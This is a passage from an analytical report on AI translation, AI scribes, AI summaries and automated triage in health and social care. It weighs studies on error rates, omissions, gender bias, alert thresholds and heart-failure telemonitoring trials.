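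The larger limit is that Feinberg and colleagues tested only physicians' speech, read aloud by an investigator. The results concern what a client hears from the professional. The professional depends on the client's own words, and the study doesn't show how well the app would handle them when the speaker is old, ill or upset.

Google Translate is also a poor stand-in for newer systems. In Chao and colleagues' study, medical interpreters gave ChatGPT a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5 and Google Translate a 2. The researchers used GPT-4o, which is already an old model, and their transcripts included patients' speech as well as doctors'. However, they typed the words in, so the test excluded speech recognition errors, and the interpreters rated only 40 selected exchanges.

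The gain may also be smaller in languages with less training text. Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short* summarises a study of written discharge instructions from a Seattle children's hospital, in which AI translations matched professional ones in Spanish but not in Chinese, Vietnamese or Somali. Agencies have the most trouble finding human interpreters for less common languages, so clients who speak them are more likely to depend on the AI.

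The most favourable result for live speech comes from a system built for clinics. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared their university's own app with certified interpreters on 33 lines of scripted English and Spanish dialogue from ear, nose and throat consultations. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on five-point scales without being told which came from the app, although they may have recognised its synthetic voice.

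The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the app was at worst only slightly poorer than the old method. The app passed on a quality if the upper confidence limit of its shortfall was below 0.30 points, a margin they set in advance. It passed on terminology (a shortfall of 0.07 points, with an upper limit of 0.18) and meaning (0.13, with a limit of 0.23), but failed on clarity (0.50) and fluency (1.13). Speech that bilingual clinicians find slightly unclear could be much harder to understand for a client with poor hearing.

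Unlike Feinberg and colleagues, Singh and colleagues also tested patients' lines, and the app passed on terminology and meaning in both directions. But an average rating can hide a dangerous error. If one line in 33 reversed the doctor's meaning and its score fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.12, about as much as the app's whole shortfall on meaning. The raters also agreed only modestly, and under a stricter margin of 0.20 the app passed only on terminology.

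The two studies can both be right, because a purpose-built system should translate short scripted lines in Spanish better than a free app translates long, rambling ones in Burmese. LingualAI costs three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with roughly $7 to $11 for an interpreter by phone or video. That gives clinics a strong reason to try it, although US rules generally don't let them rely on AI alone.

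### When the error reaches the notes

An AI scribe may write the record of a consultation held through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to interpreting errors when it does. Three medical students who spoke Spanish as their first language acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. Half affected the patient's speech and half the clinician's.

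The researchers recorded the scenes and played them to scribes from two companies, vendor A and vendor B. Two investigators then checked each note for each error. Vendor A's scribe had copied 11 of the 20 errors into its notes, and vendor B's had copied 12. Errors in the patient's speech got through most often, with eight of ten in vendor A's notes and all ten in vendor B's. Omissions were more likely to get through than additions.

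In one script, a child's caregiver says in Spanish, "No fever, but he coughs at night and wheezes when he breathes." The interpreter leaves out the wheezing. Vendor B's note mentioned a night-time cough but no wheeze, so a doctor who relied on it would have less reason to think of asthma. In person, she could listen to the child's chest, but over the phone, with an AI in between, she might never learn about the wheeze.

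The interpreter left out the wheezing, but Vendor A's note included it, apparently because the software had picked up the original Spanish. A scribe that receives only the English cannot recover what the interpreter omits.

The same scribe did worse with another patient, who said he didn't hear well and had ringing in his right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and the note recorded "no other hearing problems". The scribe had turned the interpreter's omission into a denial, so the next doctor to read the note would have less reason to ask about the patient's hearing.

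Of the ten errors the interpreter made in translating the clinician's speech, three got into one vendor's notes and two into the other's, but the rest still affected what the patient heard. In one scene, the doctor tells the patient to use a steroid cream for no more than ten days, and the interpreter drops the limit. Vendor B's note included the limit, so the researchers did not count the error as copied, but the patient never heard it. In another scene, the doctor prescribes Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter changes this to every four. Both notes said six, so a doctor who checked them would find her instruction recorded correctly and would not learn that the patient had been told to take the drug too often.

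The experiment was small, used recordings of actors instead of live consultations, and tested the scribes as they were in August 2025. Rabotin and colleagues could not tell whether the software had failed to recognise the Spanish or had recognised it but used the interpreter's English instead. Their totals include cases where an interpreter's omission led to an unsupported denial in the note. Without those cases, the totals fall to nine and 11. The interpreter was human. An AI system that both translated and wrote the notes would have access to both languages, but the notes could repeat its translation mistakes.

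### Checking a translation without knowing both languages

A translation error is a difference between two versions of a message, and each party understands only one of them. Suppose a caregiver mentions wheezing, but the translation leaves it out and reads "No fever, but he coughs at night." The caregiver can't follow the English, so she doesn't know about the omission, and the doctor sees an ordinary sentence. The doctor will notice an error only if the translation reads oddly, which happens less often when the translation is more fluent.

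Clinicians can also overestimate how well a translated consultation went. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of live consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. Patients may be no more suspicious than clinicians, since *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, notes that even imperfect AI interpretation often reassures them.

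One common check is back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the original language so that the sender can compare the result with the original text. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from discharge instructions alongside Google Translate's Chinese versions and first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 35 saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw an automated rating of the translation's quality.

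Back-translation exposed most of the dangerous errors. For a mistranslated antibiotic instruction, 94% of the physicians who saw the back-translation rightly rejected the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those who saw the rating. But only 31% rejected a faulty warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin. Back-translation did not improve the physicians' overall score, which factored in their confidence. The group with the rating scored better, largely because they were better at recognising sound translations. However, the rating passed two of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk.

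Back-translation is unreliable because a second translation can both introduce errors and repair them. In one of Feinberg and colleagues' examples, an app translated "cyst" with a word that means any swelling. If the app translated the sentence back, it might choose "cyst" again because the sentence is about the back of the knee. The doctor would then see her own word and approve a translation that is vaguer than what she said. Using a different model to translate back should help, and *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) includes this among its checks.

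People without medical training may benefit more. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), 73 English speakers who could not read Spanish made better decisions about sharing translations when they saw a back-translation or a table of questions and answers for comparing the two versions. Highlighting suspected errors did not help.

In both experiments, the person checking could read the original. A professional who receives a client's translated words can't understand the original, so the client would have to do the checking. An app can read the client's words back to her and ask if they are right. But she has to follow the question, remember what she said and be willing to object, and a client with dementia may agree to whatever the app reads back.

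In teach-back, the professional asks the client to explain in her own words what she is going to do. None of the Basel clinicians did this, though some asked whether the patient had understood. If a patient replies that she'll use the steroid cream until the rash goes, the clinician learns that she doesn't know about the ten-day limit. Unlike back-translation, teach-back can also expose a misunderstanding when the translation was perfect.

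But the client's explanation comes back through the same intermediary. A son can answer for her, as one did in Basel. A language model that has just translated "no more than ten days" might translate a vague reply to match the instruction. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. It would be worth testing, because the professional would take the answer as proof that the client had understood.

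Teach-back also covers only what the professional has told the client. It won't recover the caregiver's mention of wheezing, because the doctor doesn't know she mentioned it. The doctor could summarise what the caregiver seems to have said and ask what is missing, but the interpreter also translates that question and its answer. Someone who knows both languages has to listen to the original speech to compare it directly with the translation. A service that keeps its recordings can have a bilingual colleague check a sample, but it may have no such colleague for Burmese or Amharic, which may be why it bought the AI.

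## Summarising the client for the professional

A summary has to leave out most of what the client said, whereas a translation should keep all of it. Whether an omission matters depends on what the professional is going to decide. A doctor reviewing a woman's tablets doesn't need the story about her neighbour's hip, but a social worker might need it to find out who looks in on her.

Researchers have mostly studied AI summaries of conversations that the professional took part in. She can compare the summary with her memory of the meeting, so the AI is not her only channel. Her manager, the colleague who takes over the case and sometimes a judge also read the record, but they can't make that comparison because they weren't there. A social worker who reads the summary of an automated call can't make it either, because she wasn't on the call.

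### From recording to official record

An AI scribe captures only what is said while it is recording, so it misses anything the client says on the doorstep afterwards. Some social workers never record their clients but dictate or type notes into the tool later, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. The AI then summarises the social worker's account, which has already left things out.

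In Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some speech recognition tools use a language model to fill gaps in the transcript when the sound is poor or there are long silences. This makes the transcript easier to read, but a client who said nothing could appear to have answered.

A language model then summarises the transcript, following instructions about what to include and how to write it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested several sets of instructions on medical consultations. Under one set, the model had to use single words instead of sentences, give the dose of every medicine and note important symptoms that the patient did not have. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29. Whoever writes the instructions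 therefore decides, before the client speaks, which kinds of remark go into the record.

Finally, the social worker checks the summary, edits it if necessary and copies it into the council's case system. Some tools format documents for such systems, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, so she can file one with few changes. Lefley says some tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard. After that, anyone who wants to know what the summary left out must check the transcript, if the council kept it, or ask the client, who may not remember the conversation.

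### Four faults

A summary can omit information or contain a hallucination, such as a symptom nobody mentioned. It can also get every fact right and still mislead through its emphasis. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave an example in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said social workers had seen documents that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when they should have focused on parents whose intense arguments were distressing their child.

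The fourth fault is that the summary loses the client's own wording. A woman who says "I can't be bothered with dinner just for me" might appear in the record as having a poor appetite, or as having low mood. Both are interpretations, and they would lead to different kinds of help. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, reports that councils and suppliers worry about this because they find it unclear which parts of a record are the client's words, the AI's inferences or the social worker's conclusions.

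A professional who was not present will find an omission harder to catch than an invention, because an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. She can search the transcript for an invented remark or mention it to the client, who will probably say that it isn't true. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers checked every sentence of the note against the transcript, then went through the whole transcript to find what the note had missed. For an average consultation, that means checking 29 note sentences for inventions and 110 transcript sentences for omissions, and deciding whether each missing sentence mattered.

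Headings can expose some omissions if the model has to write "not mentioned" under the empty ones, much as CareCall rates a topic "unknown". But this works only for topics someone thought to list, and it fails if the model records a denial instead of "not mentioned", as one AI scribe did after an interpreter left out a patient's hearing loss.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

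The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, its study of these tools, in February 2026. It conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities. In an article with the same title, Parker (2026), an associate director at the Institute, reports that one tool alone was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025.

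The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could save several hours a week. Others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and clients may well say more to someone who is looking at them.

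Councils also report saving a lot of time. In a pilot in Swindon, social workers' administrative time fell by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Writing up an assessment of an adult's care needs took an hour and a half instead of four hours. The assessment conversation also got shorter, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Social workers had probably spent some of the lost hour writing while the client waited, but a client who takes a while to say what worries her now has less time to do it.

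The interviewees also described serious errors. One social worker found that an AI-generated record described symptoms of suicidal thoughts that had not come up in the conversation, and removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. Others had found misspelt names, or the names of the wrong people. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

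The social worker who removed the false mention of suicidal ideation knew what the conversation had covered. A colleague with only the record might have arranged an urgent visit, which would have given the client a chance to correct the error. But false entries can still do lasting harm. Lefley points out that if a parent tells a family court "I didn't say that" and the recording no longer exists, the court has lost its best way to check.

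Social workers spent very different amounts of time checking the documents. Some went through each one line by line and saved no time, while others took two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may explain some of the quick checks, but a heavy caseload would have the same effect. None of the interviewees said errors were getting into their own records, though some thought they had seen them in colleagues' records. Some social workers are therefore probably less thorough than they believe.

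Councils and suppliers expect the social worker to find and correct the errors, and social workers accept this as part of their professional duty. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools. It is less clear who should answer when an AI error leads to a wrong decision about someone's care. Bruff asked whether responsibility should rest with the social worker alone or extend as far as the companies that build the underlying models. Parker adds that social workers may be taking on risks they can't assess.

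Councils also disagree about where the tools are safe to use. Some bar them from safeguarding work and legally required assessments, while others allow them in both if the client consents and the social worker reviews the result. The first national guidance for England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), appeared in November and is not statutory.

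Human checking matters to the public as well. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. One of the researchers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings of a care assessment dropped sharply when the description did not mention anyone checking the AI's summary. But a client who hears that a social worker will check the record can't tell whether the check will take two minutes or an hour.

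The interviews can't show how often these errors happen. The researchers did not compare a sample of records with the recordings, and interviewees could report only errors that someone had noticed, so omissions are probably under-represented. The false suicidal ideation might appear in one record in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Bruff acknowledged that the frequency is hard to establish, partly because councils' evaluations have focused on time saved.

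### How often summaries go wrong

Measuring an error rate requires comparing summaries with what people said. Asgari and colleagues did this with transcripts of 25 mock GP consultations. They generated 450 notes in 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions to GPT-4. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

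| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so omissions were the greater danger to a reader who had only the notes. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were much more common. The 3.45% omission rate understates how common they were, because the transcripts presumably include greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

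These figures are averages over good and bad set-ups, so they are not the error rate of any one product. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make the notes more precise by having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing. Across the 25 notes, major omissions rose from 24 without this step to 47 with it, and major hallucinations rose from four to 25.

One series of revisions to the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero in 25 notes, though two major hallucinations remained. Asgari and colleagues compare their best results with an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. But they refined the instructions on the same 25 consultations they used to test them, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a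 true rate of about one note in nine. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, which was using the experiments to improve its own product.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers compared the notes with transcripts, so their rates exclude errors in speech recognition. Jiang and colleagues tested an AI scribe starting from sound recordings, but they counted unsafe outputs instead of faulty sentences, so their results aren't directly comparable.

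None of these rates comes from social care. Participants in Lacey's discussions wanted councils to monitor the accuracy of transcripts and summaries, with attention to critical omissions. Deschepper notes in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that automated scores often fail to capture whether a summary is clinically relevant and safe, so councils would need people to do this monitoring.

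An AI scribe can also catch things that a person misses. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, four social workers in South Korean home care tried one for two weeks and said it brought up information they had missed during interviews. Parker thinks that AI tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. That seems plausible when the social worker was in the room, because her memory and the AI's summary can each fill gaps in the other. After an automated call, nobody at the office has a memory of the conversation that could fill gaps in the summary.

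### When only the client's gender changes

What a summary emphasises can also depend on who the client is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He made versions of each record that differed only in the person's gender and had language models summarise them, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person. Because nothing else in the records differed, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

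Summaries written by Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental health needs compared with men's, and the gap was larger than in models that Google and Meta released in 2019, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*. Llama 3, a Meta model of the same generation as Gemma, showed no gender difference.

Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old man whose summary mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". With the gender changed, the summary suggested that the same person was "independent" despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the woman's version would have no reason to object to it, since many people with poor mobility are independent in some ways. She would have to compare the two versions to see the bias. A social worker who knew the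 woman could correct the impression, but a manager who allocated care from the summaries could not.

Rickman compared the wording of summaries, so his results don't show that any woman received less care. Both models date from 2024, and Google has since replaced the version of Gemma he tested. The contrast between the two models shows that a summariser need not have this bias, but a buyer can't assume that a given tool is free of it. A council could run the same test on its own records before choosing a tool.

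### Two accurate summaries of one call

Suppose an automated service rings a woman who lives alone and asks how she is. She says:

> I'm sleeping well, thank you. I've moved into the armchair, because I get puffed lying flat. I'm eating, yes. I've been in my slippers since Monday, my shoes won't go on. My neighbour popped in, she's had her hip done. She says I should ring the doctor, but I don't like to bother him.

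Summary A reads:

> She is sleeping well, in an armchair. She is eating. She has been wearing slippers since Monday. A neighbour who has had a hip operation visited her. She does not like to bother the doctor.

Summary B reads:

> She gets breathless lying flat and now sleeps in an armchair. Her shoes have not fitted since Monday. Her neighbour has told her to ring the doctor, but she does not like to bother him.

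Both summaries are 35 words long, and every sentence in them is accurate. Summary A describes a comfortable woman with a friendly neighbour, while Summary B describes someone who struggles to breathe when she lies down and whose feet may be swelling. Both symptoms can be signs of heart failure, so a social worker who read Summary B should get someone to see her that day.

Both summaries would pass a check for hallucinations, and a simple count of omissions would wrongly favour Summary A. The woman mentioned about ten things. Summary A leaves out three: the breathlessness, the shoes that won't go on and the neighbour's advice. Summary B leaves out five, including the hip operation and the fact that she is eating. To see that Summary B is better, a reviewer has to judge which omissions matter, as the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study did.

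Both summaries also report that she does not like to bother the doctor. In Summary A, this sounds as if she doesn't need him, while in Summary B it explains why she hasn't rung. Changing "puffed" to "breathless" does no harm, because a nurse would understand either word the same way. "Reports respiratory symptoms" would be more formal but much less useful, because it omits that the symptoms come on when she lies flat.

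Summary A still mentions the armchair, and an experienced nurse might wonder why the woman sleeps there and ring her to ask. If the model had shortened the sentence to "She is sleeping well", that clue would have gone too. An office could reduce the risk by requiring summaries to quote the client directly on anything about her health. The social worker would then read "I get puffed lying flat", provided the model had picked that sentence to quote.

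## Deciding what reaches the professional

A good summary helps a client who is short of breath only if somebody reads it in time. Few social workers can read every summary on the day it arrives, so someone or something has to decide which they see first and which they may never open. Hospitals call this triage. A nurse, a telephone operator or a program can do it, and the client rarely knows her place in the line.

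### From call to response

Automated triage usually has five steps:

1. The system takes an input, such as a transcript, a key press or a weight reading.
2. It applies a rule ("flag anyone who mentions chest pain") or gives the client a score, often an estimate of how likely she is to be in trouble.
3. It raises an alert if the rule applies or the score passes a threshold.
4. The alert joins a queue, in order of urgency or of arrival.
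5. A member of staff opens the alert and decides what to do.

The order in which clients reach the professional matters as much as the alert. Cleveland Clinic describes a case, not involving AI, in which a family health centre found that some patients who needed prompt attention were waiting for a nurse to ring back. Its telephone operators now use a list of key words to sort callers. They put anyone with chest pain or shortness of breath straight through to a hotline and schedule nurse call-backs for less urgent callers.

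Lists of key words are easy to check, but they can miss a symptom described in other words. The woman in the armchair said she got "puffed". A human operator or a current language model would probably connect that with shortness of breath, but a program that only matched the words "shortness of breath" would not.

CareCall's first version, in 2020, had a sensible safeguard against this kind of failure. It asked people in quarantine two yes-or-no questions, one about fever and one about respiratory symptoms. *CareCall* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) explains that the software sent the record of a call to public health staff if it detected a symptom or was unsure what the person had said. One sample reply to the fever question begins "Yeah. Nothing like that." A program that only checked for a yes would misread this reply, but one that can register uncertainty can refer it to a person.

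In 13,904 calls in the city of Seongnam, the software missed one report of symptoms and raised false alarms in 0.92% of conversational turns. The false alarm rate fell from 1.95% in the first month to 0.72% in the next three as the developers learned from its errors. The software's sensitivity can't be calculated because the paper doesn't give the number of people who reported symptoms. One miss would mean the software caught 99% of them if there were 100, but only 90% if there were ten. People also hung up before the end of 14.6% of calls, although they had a duty to take them, and the error count excludes any symptoms they hadn't yet mentioned.

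### The price of one more client

The agency with 1,000 clients has 20 in trouble in a given week, and its channel flags 18 of them. If the channel's specificity is 95%, it also flags 49 of the 980 clients who are not in trouble, so staff receive 67 alerts. Lowering the threshold might raise the channel's sensitivity to 95% but reduce its specificity to 85%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
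|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Clients in trouble flagged | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 |
| All alerts | 67 | 166 |
| Staff time at 15 minutes each | about 17 hours | about 42 hours |

The lower threshold adds 99 alerts, which take staff about 25 more hours a week, and only one of them concerns a client in trouble. To find the twentieth client, staff would have to ring the remaining 834 people, which would take another 208 hours. The extra 25 hours are much easier to justify if the client has an acute hernia than if she has run out of milk, so an agency has to decide what counts as trouble before it can choose a sensible threshold.

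It also needs to know how much time its staff have. Suppose they can deal with only 67 alerts a week. If they take the longer list in order of arrival, they will reach about eight of the 19 clients in trouble. If they start with the highest scores, they will deal with the same 67 people as under the higher threshold and reach 18 of the 19. A low threshold can therefore do serious harm unless the system sorts the queue by score.

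Alarm fatigue makes the lower threshold even less attractive. About one alert in nine is real under the lower threshold, compared with about one in four under the higher one. Staff who keep ringing people who turn out to be fine tend to check later alerts more slowly or less carefully. If the longer list leads staff to dismiss just two of the 19 real alerts, they will help 17 clients, one fewer than they could have helped with the shorter list.

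A manager who sees staff spend 42 hours a week mostly on people who are fine will want to raise the threshold for flagging clients. The hours saved would show on the next timesheet, but no record would show that the system had stopped flagging a client in trouble. Asking clients for more information is a safer way to cut the workload. If the AI asked each flagged client one more question during the call, and the answers cleared half of the false alarms without clearing anyone in trouble, staff would receive about 92 alerts instead of 166 and still find 19 clients in trouble. The agency would have to test whether such a question exists.

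### CareCall's alerts

Chung Yun-hee's case shows how hard it can be to know which alerts to keep. She had crawled to the bathroom, drenched in sweat, when CareCall rang. Doctors told her afterwards she could have been in serious trouble if she had arrived at the hospital any later. The system had only a few strained words and a hang-up as evidence, and The Star's account does not establish which of them set off the alert.

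If the hang-up triggered the alert, applying that rule to everyone would take a lot of staff time. If the agency's clients hung up as often as people did in Seongnam in 2020, calling each of them once a week would produce 146 such alerts, or more than 36 hours of work. Most would come from people who were busy or bored. An office looking for alerts to switch off might well start with these, and would then lose the kind that helped a woman too ill to talk.

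For the client with a fractured rib, the alert read "pain around the chest". This vagueness was useful because chest pain can also come from a heart attack, and the software didn't have to distinguish between the two. A social worker who sees such an alert can ring the client directly and, if necessary, ask local officials to step in.

The Star also describes a client with mild dementia who was lost when CareCall's scheduled call came. She answered, which allowed officials to find her. The timing was lucky, since the service calls only once or twice a week. Any caller who noticed her confusion could have helped in the same way.

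The remark about being "ready to die" poses the opposite problem, because the AI can't always tell a figure of speech from a crisis. Ringing back is still worth the time. If one such remark in 20 were serious, staff would spend five hours on follow-up for each person at risk. The greater danger is that after 19 cheerful replies, a busy social worker assumes the twentieth will be cheerful too.

### Duke's nurse line

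Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses an AI agent on the phone line that patients call to reach triage nurses. Ellipsis Health's agent, Sage, collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. The institute will introduce it at all eight of its locations after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to the nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. The share fell from 75% to 26%, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*.

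Of every 1,000 calls, 750 used to go straight to a triage nurse and 260 now do. Many of the other 490 callers probably want to move an appointment or ask about a form, which isn't a job for an oncology nurse. But a patient might want to move her appointment because she has felt hot since last night. During chemotherapy, even a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection, as Yesil points out. If one in 100 of those 490 calls involved such a symptom, about five patients would depend on the software to detect it. The fall from 75% to 26% doesn't measure how many of those symptoms the software detects.

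The agent may still make patients safer. With fewer routine calls on the line, someone with a serious side effect can reach a nurse sooner, and the nurse can spend longer on each call. Duke's projected saving is 7,200 staff hours a year, or roughly three and a half full-time jobs across the eight sites. The benefit to patients depends on whether Duke gives those hours to people with symptoms or cuts them from the budget.

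Yesil argues that hospitals should track whether urgent cases reach a nurse, as well as the time saved. To check this, a nurse could listen to a random sample of the calls that the agent kept from nurses, since the calls it passed on could reveal only its false alarms. If 300 of these calls contained no missed symptoms, Duke could be 95% confident that the true rate of missed symptoms among them was below about 1%. At five minutes a call, that would take 25 hours. A 1% rate is still too high for infections during chemotherapy, but 3,000 calls with no missed symptoms would lower the limit to about 0.1%. That would take 250 hours, less than 4% of the projected time saving.

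These patients have channels other than Sage. They see staff when they come for treatment, and they can go to an emergency department. Between appointments, though, they may use only the telephone line, and a patient who has just told the hospital's own system that she feels hot may assume that someone will act on it.

### Nurses who deal with the alerts

Filtering often moves work from one group of staff to another. Duke's endocrinology division receives hundreds of electronic messages from patients each week, many of them administrative. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, a team of nurses began to intercept them all, answering what they could and forwarding the rest. Fewer messages reached the doctors, but the nurses took on a substantial new workload. Software could relieve the nurses, but someone would then have to deal with its mistakes.

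Accounts that Wells and Park gathered for the AI Now Institute suggest that this is often a nurse as well. Their composite nurse, Susan, is with a patient in Room 403 when an alert from a "virtual nurse" sends her to someone at risk of falling in Room 412. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. The alert may be right, but it takes Susan away from the patient in Room 403, which the agency's 15 minutes don't account for. Susan also spends much of the night looking for errors in AI-written summaries and orders, and by morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

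Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, so their story can show what goes wrong but not how often. They also report that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. That matters for alarm fatigue, because a nurse who ignores a false alarm saves a few minutes, but if she ignores a real one, there is a record that the system warned her. She therefore has good reason to respond to every alarm, even when this takes her from a patient who needs her more. Susan couldn't find anyone on staff who could override the scheduling software, and if the alerts work the same way, nurses who know that a threshold is wrong won't be able to change it.

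### Two heart failure trials

Remote monitoring for heart failure provides much more evidence on whether collecting and sorting information helps patients. A failing heart lets fluid build up in the body, so sudden weight gain can warn of a crisis. Hospitals have tried for two decades to catch such signs in patients at home, mostly with technology much simpler than current AI.

Tele-HF, an American trial, tested something close to an automated check-in call, except that the patients did the calling. Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010), in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, assigned 1,653 people who had recently been in hospital to usual care or to phoning an automated system every day. Callers used the telephone keypad to answer recorded questions about their symptoms and weight. Certain answers raised an alert, and staff at the patient's cardiology practice then had to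 contact the patient and document what they did.

The calls made no detectable difference. Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or gone back into hospital, compared with 51.5% of the others. The confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points in favour of monitoring to 5.6 against, so a small benefit remains possible, but not one as large as earlier, smaller studies found.

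TIM-HF2, a German trial, had a better result. Its patients used home devices to send daily readings to a centre staffed around the clock by heart failure specialists and nurses. The main outcome was days lost in a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024), a review whose authors include the trial's investigators, reports an average of 17.8 days lost with monitoring and 24.2 without. The death rate was 30% lower with monitoring, though the confidence interval runs from 4% to 50%.

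| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | United States, from 2006 | Germany, from 2013 |
| Patients | 1,653 | 1,538 |
| Median age | 61 | About 73 |
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Within 30 days | Within 12 months |
| Daily information | Symptoms and weight | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood oxygen, self-rated well-being |
| Who dealt with it | Practice staff, on weekdays | Specialist centre, open 24 hours |
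| Follow-up | 180 days | 12 months |
| Deaths, monitored against usual care | 11.1% against 11.4% | 7.9 against 11.3 per 100 patient-years |

Patients also used the two systems very differently. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored group never called. Among the rest, the share who called at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% by week 26, or about 47% of the whole group, even though the system sent reminders after two missed days and staff then followed up. *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients* (Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) analysed TIM-HF2 data that come to about 320 days of readings per patient over the year, including patients who died before it ended. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap is large. Standing on a scale that sends its own reading takes less effort than using a telephone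 menu, and patients may persist for longer when they know that a nurse looks at the result every day.

Tele-HF also sent staff 29,163 alerts, a median of 21 per patient. Over the same period, 227 monitored patients went back into hospital with heart failure, or about one for every 128 alerts. Every two or three weeks, staff at Yale checked for alerts with no documented response and contacted the practices about them, but an ordinary office has no outside team to do this.

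The researchers worried that patients would delay seeking help because they believed the system would alert someone at once. A report of breathlessness on a Friday evening might go unread until Monday. The researchers therefore told every patient to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent, and the trial recorded no adverse events. They also excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, who would have been least able to use this second route. If the automated calls had been the only channel, the results could have been worse than neutral.

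TIM-HF2 may have succeeded because it had staff. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a later review, supports this reading, crediting the continuous presence of clinicians and a plan for responding quickly when a patient got worse. Chaudhry and colleagues had themselves seen readmissions reduced by 44 percentage points in an earlier, small trial that relied on a single skilled nurse. The German INH study, in which specialist nurses telephoned patients but no readings were sent automatically, also found fewer deaths, although hospital admissions tended to rise and the study found no difference in its combined measure of deaths and hospital stays. A nurse who sends a deteriorating patient to hospital adds an admission and may save a life, so counting readmissions can make good monitoring look useless.

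The first TIM-HF trial does not fit this explanation well. It used the same kind of centre, with staff on duty around the clock. It found no effect on deaths among 710 patients, even though *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* reports that 81% of the monitored group sent at least 70% of their daily readings. Afterwards, the investigators looked for the kinds of patient who seemed to have benefited and used those findings to choose patients for TIM-HF2.

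Monitoring can only help people who are going to get into trouble, and choosing people at high risk also makes the alerts more reliable. If 100 of the agency's 1,000 clients were in trouble instead of 20, the same channel, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would raise 90 real alerts and 45 false ones, so two in three would be real instead of about one in four. Results like TIM-HF2's probably require a staffed centre, but the first trial suggests that having one isn't enough.

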